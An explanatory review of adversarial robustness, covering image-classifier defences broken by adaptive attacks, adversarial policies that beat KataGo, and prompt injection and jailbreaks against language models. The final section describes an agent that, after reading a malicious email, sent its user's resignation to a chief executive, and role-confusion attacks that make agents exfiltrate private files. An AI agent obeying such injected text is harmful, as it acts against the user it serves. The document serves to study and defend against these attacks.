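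One of these methods trained the network to put attacked images into an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the complete network, including the extra class. It succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before. Five of the ten methods gave no protection against adaptive attacks, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The designers had relied on differences between attacked and natural images that seemed intrinsic, but attackers could deliberately remove them.

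Attackers use a gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. Many defences of the following year made this gradient useless, often by accident. For example, a defence might clean up each image with a step that has no usable gradient. An attacker can get around this by running the step normally, then calculating the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

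In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attackers, but none had a proof. Seven relied on attackers being unable to use the model's gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with the result they had reported.

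By 2020, nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences based on a variety of ideas and got around all of them. The attacks needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on every defence. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected clear progress but found defences failing in the same way as before. He pointed out that designers have little reason to attack their own work thoroughly, because a defence they manage to break is hard to publish.

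Carlini's later talk included an extreme case from a top security conference. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and its designers' attack raised this to nearly 100% instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. More recently, some researchers hoped to defend networks with diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove it, along with any attack. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that two teams have since broken this defense, in part by calculating the gradients correctly.

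The failures of past defences are a good reason to expect that a new defence tested only by its designers will break too. They are weaker evidence that robust classifiers are impossible, because so many of those defences shared one flaw. They made adversarial examples harder to find without making them much rarer, so dozens of these failures may count as only a few independent cases. Adversarial training did make adversarial examples rarer, and it has survived the same scrutiny.

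### Progress on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with a fixed set of strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks from the leaderboard with undefended ones.

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Typical undefended network | 94.8% | 0% |
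| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Most robust network in Bunzel's comparison (2026) | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The 2017 figure comes from a weaker set of attacks, so the improvement is probably a little larger than it looks. But all the figures for attacked images are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tested networks from the years in between, including one from 2020 with 60% robust accuracy and one from 2023 with 71%. Carlini had expected faster progress. In 2020, the trend seemed to point to about 90% within a few years, but then flattened.

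Robustness still reduces ordinary accuracy. The best undefended network classifies 99.5% of ordinary images correctly. The most robust network is 5.9 percentage points behind, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on these images. Part of the gap comes from differences in design, but robust CIFAR-10 networks still lose 7.6 points on average compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The loss in accuracy is larger on harder tasks. The ten most robust networks trail the best undefended one by an average of 13 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, and by 21 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small ones.

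For more than a decade, it has been correct to forecast that the next classifier would have adversarial examples. Forecasting that a particular CIFAR-10 image would have one within the usual limit on changes to the image was correct almost every time for undefended networks. For the most robust network, that forecast would now be wrong about three times in four, judging by known attacks.

This progress has not reached the products that most people use. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using public models and an attack method from the 2010s. The images also fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests where the images were meant to make a model misidentify a person or to evade a content filter.

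### Randomized smoothing and its certificates

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below some size can alter the label, so the guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave such a proof for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label.

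Let *σ* be the amount of noise, *p*_A the probability of the most common label and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change if the attacker's change is shorter than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With two labels, *σ* = 0.5 and *p*_A = 90%, the certified radius *R* is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with these probabilities. Moving the image moves all its noisy copies with it, and the label changes only if at least half of the copies get a different label. For two labels, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The attacker then has to move the image by *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) before half of the copies cross the boundary, and this distance is the radius in the formula. In practice the probabilities are estimated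 from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet.

| Certified radius | Images with the correct label and this guarantee | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 of the image's numbers by 8 steps each. The guarantees are weak compared with the leaderboard's ImageNet test, which lets attackers change all 150,528 numbers by 4 steps each, a change with a length of about 6. But the guarantees show that neural networks, combined with a vote over noisy copies of the image, can be provably free of small adversarial examples around many real photographs. Vulnerability to changes that small is therefore not intrinsic to every system built on a neural network.

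Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating such certificates as proof of security. A certificate guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, not that the label is right. An already altered image can receive a certificate for its wrong label, and a classifier that labels everything a cat would receive one for every image. The certificates also don't cover changes such as rotation. Robustness is easy to achieve without accuracy, so any claim that the weakness is intrinsic has to be about accurate classifiers.

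### Five explanations and their forecasts

Researchers have proposed many causes. Five of them lead to different expectations about new architectures.

| Explanation | Cause of the weakness | Forecast for a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | Networks react to small changes much as linear classifiers do | Strongly nonlinear designs would resist, if developers could train them |
| Non-robust features | Images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't use | Any design trained only for accuracy on the same data would learn them |
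| High-dimensional geometry | With thousands of inputs, almost every image is close to some mistake | Any design would fail unless its mistakes became extremely rare |
| Superposition | Networks store more features than they have neurons, so features interfere | Designs with less overlap would resist, but could store fewer features |
| Excess dimensions | Networks confidently give each label to a vast range of meaningless images | Any design would fail unless that range became much narrower |

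Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that image classifiers have adversarial examples because they are locally linear. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes this as the generally accepted explanation at the time. Later results count against it as a full explanation. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was very far from linear. It kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so its output jumped abruptly when the input changed slightly. This was an imperfect test, because the jumps mainly hid the gradient from attackers. But adversarial training also makes networks more robust without replacing their nearly linear components, so those components do not by themselves make a network as fragile as an undefended one.

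The case for non-robust features rests on a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images so that a network would mislabel them, for instance classifying a dog as a cat, and then gave the images those wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images learned to classify many ordinary, unaltered images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained features that help predict the label. This would also explain why one adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures, since they all learn from similar data. If so, a failure that recurs across architectures is weaker evidence about the architectures than it seems.

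Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation of the same facts. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which works because only a few features are usually active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their small overlaps with one target feature add up, much as tiny pixel changes add up in a linear classifier.

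Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network's features overlap because they share units, makes networks easier to attack. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Nobody knows how to control overlap directly in a real network, so for ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. An indirect measure suggested that it does. This supports a link between superposition and vulnerability to attack but doesn't show that superposition is the main cause.

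### Regions with 3,060 dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues looked at all the images that a network labels as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this region, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident. They then estimated the number of dimensions of the region, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. One of their measures was the participation ratio,

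*d* = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ²

where *λ*ᵢ is the variance in direction *i*. If the images vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, *d* equals *k*.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, *d* was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions nearly fills the space of possible images, so every image is close to the region for every label. In a simplified model that treats the regions as ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose. The average squared distance between two random images is about 512.

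They tested two predictions on 18 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions that were further from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their narrowest classes, however, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer, whereas nearly all other samples looked like noise.

The pattern is striking, but the two predictions are less independent of robustness than they sound. The sampling starts from random noise, which already varies in almost every direction. If a small change makes a network confident, the samples stay close to where they started and keep nearly all of those dimensions. A high count may therefore partly measure how easily the network is fooled. The 90% threshold also affects the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even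 about real photographs, so the threshold selects more extreme images for them. A better test would be to train a network specifically to have narrower regions. If it became robust without adversarial training, that would support the explanation much more strongly.

The finding also held for CLIP, which has a different architecture and learns to match images with captions instead of fixed labels. CLIP had similarly large regions, even for a caption made of random letters.

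### What the inevitability theorems assume

Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2018 that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some kinds of data. Their proof uses the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and a region of any shape fills half the space of possible images, then less than 1% of the space is more than a distance of 1 from that region, and less than a millionth is more than a distance of 2 from it.

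Now suppose that a classifier gives the label "cat" to at most half of all possible images. The images with other labels fill at least half of the space, so nearly every possible image is close to one of them. For cat images to be safe, they have to be concentrated in the tiny part of the space that is further away. Let *V* be the highest density of cat images at any point, relative to spreading them evenly over the whole space. The share of cat images that the classifier gets right and that have no adversarial example within distance *ε* is then at most

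*V* × e^(−π*ε*²)/(2π*ε*)

At *ε* = 2, which for CIFAR-10 means changing every number by about 9 steps, the share of cat images that are not vulnerable is at most *V* × 0.0000003. If *V* is 1,000, almost every cat image is vulnerable, whatever the architecture. If *V* is above about 4 million, this limit exceeds 100%, so the formula rules out nothing.

Real images are probably far more concentrated than that. A simple task might be to separate dark images, in which every number is below 0.4, from light images, in which every number is above 0.6. A classifier that checks whether the average is above 0.5 gets all of them right, and an attacker needs a change of length at least 5.5 to fool it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the density *V* for dark images is at least 2.5^3072, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so photographs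 also occupy a tiny part of the space. The high-dimensional explanation in the table above also depends on how widely real images are spread.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a different kind of result in 2021. Suppose that a model with *p* parameters learns from *n* examples with *d* inputs each, and that it fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow. Leaving out some smaller factors, its output must then be able to change at a rate of at least

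√(*nd*/*p*)

per unit of change in the input. To keep this rate low, the model needs around *nd* parameters, although about *n* are enough to fit the labels. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, *nd* is about 150 million.

The theorem sets a minimum size for smooth models, but it does not prove that all models are fragile. It assumes that the inputs are well spread out, that the model fits noise in the labels, and that the model's output depends smoothly on parameters of limited size. The minimum might not apply to a small model that ignores the noise, and a large model could meet it and still be easy to fool. The theorem is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' observation that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification, so it gives some reason to expect scale to help.

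Experiments suggest that scale helps, but slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with visible changes such as geometric patterns, blurring and artistic styles. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and ten times the model size with a rate about 13 points lower. The attacks did not search for the worst possible change, so the gains could be smaller against a white-box attacker.

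### Whether human vision is a counterexample

People easily recognise the cat in an attacked photograph, which seems to show that an accurate and robust classifier is possible. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort images covered with geometric patterns into ten classes. The participants were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while several models often did much worse even with the faintest pattern.

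The comparison favours people in two ways. Human judgement determines the correct label, so if a change altered what everyone saw, researchers would say that the picture had changed, not that people had been fooled. Machines are also marked wrong on some attacked images that fool people too. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study that projected a ceiling of about 90% for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, partly because of such images. The best current network is about 15 points below that ceiling and 25 points below a perfect score.

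People's other advantage is that nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain. Attackers can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, but for people they have to use images designed to fool machines and hope that these fool people too. Many defences also withstood attacks designed for other networks before they were broken.

Even these indirect attacks have some effect on people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations made them choose the wrong class more often. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither did. People picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale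 of 0 to 255.

These effects are tiny compared with the error of a network that confidently classifies a cat as guacamole. Human vision is therefore good evidence that an accurate recognition system can resist attacks designed for other systems. Every undefended network tested so far has been much less resistant to such attacks. Human vision can't show that any accurate classifier would withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works. It is also weak evidence about the next neural network, because people learn to see from years of moving, three-dimensional scenes rather than from 50,000 labelled photographs.

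## Go programs and the test of changing the architecture

The Go program that FAR.AI cited in its 2023 essay played better than any human, so its defeats are hard to explain by a lack of skill. Researchers have since looked for the cause by changing one part of the program and checking whether the weakness remains.

### How a Go program chooses its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

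KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Like DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates the chance of winning. The search tries out promising moves and likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of visits per move is roughly the number of positions it examines before playing.

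In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes how the program learns through self-play, meaning games against itself:

1. KataGo plays both sides of many games, searching before every move.
2. The search finds better moves than the network would suggest alone.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict those better moves and the winner of each game.
4. The improved network makes the next round of searching stronger.

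There are good reasons to expect a program like this to resist attack. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can adjust thousands of pixel values at once. The program has also trained against an opponent that was trying to win. Making the program robust need not weaken its play, because a perfect Go player would beat attackers and ordinary opponents alike. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

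### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program specifically to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

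Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The team blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large group of stones that closed into a loop, then captured the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

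Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It won most games however long KataGo searched.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

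The adversary loses even to amateurs and wins only by exploiting a specific blind spot. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are, because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict their moves.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a July 2026 match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Other people have used loops to beat several more programs.

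### Why a loop might confuse a convolutional network

As far as outsiders can tell, all of these programs used convolutional networks. In each layer, the values at a point depend mainly on those at neighbouring points in the previous layer, so information crosses the board in small steps.

In a 2023 discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu explained how a network could miscount a group's liberties. The network might count them by passing running totals from stone to stone, which works for a row of stones. But in a loop, the totals can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again, so a group with 5 liberties might look as if it had 10. An ordinary program can avoid this by keeping a list of the points it has already counted. A network would have to learn a more complicated method and would gain little from it, because such large loops probably occur in fewer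 than one game in a thousand.

Wu's evidence was that KataGo stopped misjudging a position when someone edited it to break the loop, even if the stones inside the loop remained surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main cause was convolution together with a shortage of examples, but had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

In the same discussion, Wang and colleagues also raised the possibility that self-play was at fault. A program that only plays itself may never explore positions that neither side tends to create. The failures of six Go programs could not show whether convolutional networks or self-play was responsible, because all six probably had both, so they amounted to little more than one independent case on this question.

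### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to remove the weakness, each against the original adversary and then against new adversaries trained against the defended program.

The simplest defence was to train on chosen positions. From December 2022, Wu had a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, begin from positions that already contained loops. The original adversary then won no more games. But Tseng and colleagues trained it further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. Another new adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to loops. It used a rule against repeating earlier positions, which almost never affects the right move. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same whichever version of the rule was in force.

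Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. The last adversary still won 90% of games against the final version of KataGo, and 42% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made some attacks much less reliable when KataGo searched for longer. All of these adversaries still used loops, in variations that people find about equally easy to handle.

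The last defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board within a single layer. The training method was similar to KataGo's and used only games that the transformer had played against itself, so it could not pick up mistakes from a convolutional program's games. With 32,768 visits per move, the transformer played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. It still misjudged loops, even on an 11-by-11 board.

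| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Win rate of an adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chosen positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Low single digits | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

KataGo and the transformer used different amounts of search in these tests, so the table doesn't show which defence was best. But as with defences for image classifiers, testing only with the old attack would have made each defence look almost completely successful.

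### What replacing the network can rule out

The transformer test replaces a Go program's convolutional network with a transformer, keeping the other components as similar as possible, to see whether the weakness survives. The transformer was also vulnerable, so a Go program can have the weakness without convolution. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play was a likely candidate.

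The first half of that conclusion is slightly too strong. Convolution could still have caused the weakness in KataGo while something else caused it in the transformer, or it could worsen a weakness that has another cause. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, gwern, who had suspected convolution, conceded the point but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different. Wu replied that it was still an attack with a loop. There are so many kinds of loop that the one a particular adversary uses means little.

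Tseng and colleagues also could not keep everything else the same. They trained the transformer for 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 15,000 for KataGo, and it played worse than KataGo with the same amount of search. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would avoid the weakness.

The argument that self-play caused the failures works by elimination, so it holds only if the other possible causes have been ruled out. Besides self-play, the transformer and the convolutional programs were all neural networks that chose moves with a similar search, and very few large loops had come up in their training. Showing that self-play was responsible would require changing the training.

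### A convolutional network trained on human games

An experiment designed for another purpose provides this test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 paper, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested whether mixing transformer layers into a convolutional network would improve its play. For 19-by-19 Go, they saved computing power by training on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. A purely convolutional network and a mixed one then each played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from positions that already contained loops. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%.

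Together with the earlier results, this covers four combinations of network and training.

| Network | Trained by self-play | Trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | KataGo lost 97% of games | Lost 70% |
| With transformer layers | Lost 78% to an adapted adversary | Lost 24% to the original adversary |

The percentages can't be compared across the table, because the games started from different positions and used different amounts of search. But the convolutional network in the right-hand column had never trained by self-play and still usually lost. The positions were winnable, since the mixed network won most of its games from them. So self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness either, although the evidence comes from a single network.

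Both results fit the explanation Wu gave in 2024 in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. Large loops are rare in both human games and self-play, and what a network learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over to them well enough. Changing the source of the games would therefore not help much. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that adding examples has corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. But groups can differ in size, shape and liberties in too many ways for examples to cover every combination. People usually understand the idea after seeing a few cases.

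The mixed network's 24% is weak evidence that transformer layers fix the problem, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's first defence had done even better against the original adversary before a retrained one defeated it. The researchers got more useful evidence from 24 recorded games with loops, where they measured how accurately each network judged which player would end up owning the stones. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Convolution therefore probably makes loops harder to judge, but removing it does not eliminate the weakness.

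### Changing the training instead

The matching experiment is to change the training method and see whether the failure goes away. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) did this for games in which an exact solver can determine who should win. In one game, standard AlphaZero training failed badly but succeeded with an added signal based on the property that determines perfect play, so the standard training was at fault there. The added signal did not consistently reduce a related kind of error, in which a player wins a self-play game from a theoretically lost position. The method would also be hard to apply to Go, where nobody knows a simple property that determines perfect play.

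For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods developed for the board game Stratego. If such a program withstood newly trained adversaries, that would be much stronger evidence that self-play causes the weakness than removing convolution provided. If it failed too, a shortage of examples and poor generalisation would become more likely explanations.

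KataGo's own move to transformers allows another test. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo's new transformer-based network gives significantly stronger analysis and misreads complicated fights less often. Stronger ordinary play is little reason to expect it to handle loops, since KataGo was already superhuman when the adversary beat it. Attacking the new network would show whether the 2025 transformer failed only because it was weaker and had trained for less time. The record so far suggests that a newly trained adversary would still find a loop that works, perhaps with more compute.

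### Applying the test to language models

Researchers could run the same kind of test on language models by replacing the transformer with a different design. A state-space model updates a fixed-size summary as it reads a text, and a diffusion model produces a whole passage and refines it over several steps. If the transformer design causes a weakness such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, these models should resist attacks that work on comparable transformers.

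To compare designs fairly, researchers would need to train each one on the same data, with the same safety training, until the models were about equally capable. Companies' released models don't allow a fair comparison because they also differ in size, data and safety training. Researchers would also have to develop new attacks for each design, since the Go transformer looked almost safe until its attackers adapted. If every design then failed, the shared data and training would be the most likely causes. If one resisted the attacks, the weakness would be contingent for language models as a whole, though it could still be intrinsic to transformers.

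## Prompt injection and jailbreaks in language models

Two kinds of attack have worked on nearly every language model that experts have tested seriously. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a cyberattack. In a prompt injection, a model obeys instructions in text it reads, such as a web page. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

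Prompt injection is most dangerous in agents, which can act as well as answer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack, found by the company's automated testing, on the agent built into the Atlas browser. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

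Some security experts argue that prompt injection results from how language models read text, so better training may never remove it. Forecasts about jailbreaks rely more on past attacks.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An application combines its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text into a single sequence of tokens, and the language model predicts what comes next. In December 2025, David C set out the security consequences in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

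Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. If one CV contains an instruction to approve the applicant, the model may follow it. According to David C, this is because a language model only predicts the next token, so it has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that these defenses all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

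Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", compared it to scams that target people, and said the nature of the problem made firm guarantees difficult. This adds the judgement of a company that attacks and defends a real product, but OpenAI didn't make the argument about a single stream of tokens or offer another argument from the design.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

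Many programmers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older weakness that has a reliable fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into an SQL command that looks up the visitor's account. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. Attackers have exploited this mistake for nearly 30 years, sometimes to copy or change an entire database.

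Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the visitor's name, which fixes the command's structure. It then sends the visitor's text, which the database treats only as a value for that slot. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better tools and defaults. As with memory-safe languages and buffer overflows, failures declined once programmers no longer had to avoid the mistake by hand every time.

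Let *i* be the trusted instructions and *d* the outside text. The two systems use them differently:

- parameterised query: the command's structure is *S*(*i*), and *d* only fills in values;
- language model: the next token comes from a probability distribution P(token | *i*, *d*).

No choice of *d* can change *S*(*i*). In a language model, *d* can affect the probability of any later token, including the tokens that cause an agent's software to send an email or make a payment.

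Ordinary language makes it even harder to separate instructions from information cleanly. "The front door is locked, so use the side entrance" contains both. Users also often want outside text to direct the model, for example when they ask an agent to answer the questions in an email. A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would resist prompt injection but be much less useful.

David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that attackers will sometimes succeed and limit the damage they can do.

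### Whether models can tell who is speaking

The single-stream argument does not prove that prompt injection is impossible to prevent. Chat software surrounds each piece of text with markers that identify it as, for example, the developer's instructions, the user's message or the output of a tool, which includes web pages and emails. Outsiders normally can't add these markers. The stream therefore contains reliable information about where each piece of text came from, and a model could in principle learn to rely on it.

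People also receive instructions and data through the same senses. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a restaurant worker at a drive-through window, who hears both orders and tricks but doesn't hand over the contents of the cash drawer. However, a scammer posing as a police officer on the phone persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. The failure rate can therefore be low with a shared channel, though people don't show that it can be zero. The essay calls prompt injection unsolvable at one point, but its later statement that nobody knows whether a single-channel model could be immune fits the evidence better.

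Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models actually rely on the role markers. Their method had three steps:

1. They placed identical passages of web text under each of five role markers.
2. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker.
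3. They took messages from 200 real conversations, marked the users' words as tool output, and applied the classifier.

In all four models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76–88% to "user" and less than 20% to "tool output". If the models had relied on the markers, it would have identified the messages as tool output. The models represented text that sounded like a user much as they represented text that really came from one. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

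The measurement also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate was 2% when the model's confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that should work only if a model mistakes the source of a text. On a standard set of harmful chat requests, earlier methods had succeeded at most 4% of the time against six OpenAI models. The new attack succeeded 17–52% of the time against the three GPT-5 models and more than 80% against the other three.

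Ye and colleagues conclude that a robust defence needs "boundaries that survive into representation", meaning the model's internal activity must depend on a text's real source rather than on how the text sounds. Otherwise, developers can only train models to recognise known attacks one by one. If that training teaches a model to reject anything resembling an attack, the model will also reject some of its user's real requests.

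Under this condition, the weakness depends on what current models have learned, so future models may not share it. Other researchers are already trying to build the source of each token into the model's internal representation. The classifier could be used to check whether they have succeeded, which would be more informative than another good score against old attacks. But Ye and colleagues examined the internal activity of only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may differ. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, argued that even completely rebuilt models would not recognise roles infallibly, and that people have never come close to doing so either. Even perfect recognition would not stop every attack, because a false invoice can fool an agent that correctly identifies it as coming from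 outside.

### Prompt injection rates in 2026

Attack success rates have fallen substantially between recent models. The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, as reported by *Prompt Injection Robustness* and Digital Applied (2026). The security company Gray Swan ran the first test with the UK AI Security Institute, using 19 scenarios.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
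|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 18% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 14% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% |
| Coding tasks, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Coding tasks, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.41% |

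In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would succeed about 10% of the time in 100 attempts. Mythos Preview's rate after 100 attempts was still near zero, which suggests that repeating similar attacks helps an attacker little. But an attacker can also send the same email to many people. If a million of their agents read it and 0.1% follow its instructions, the attacker controls a thousand agents. That failure rate would be excellent for most kinds of software error, but it can still be too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

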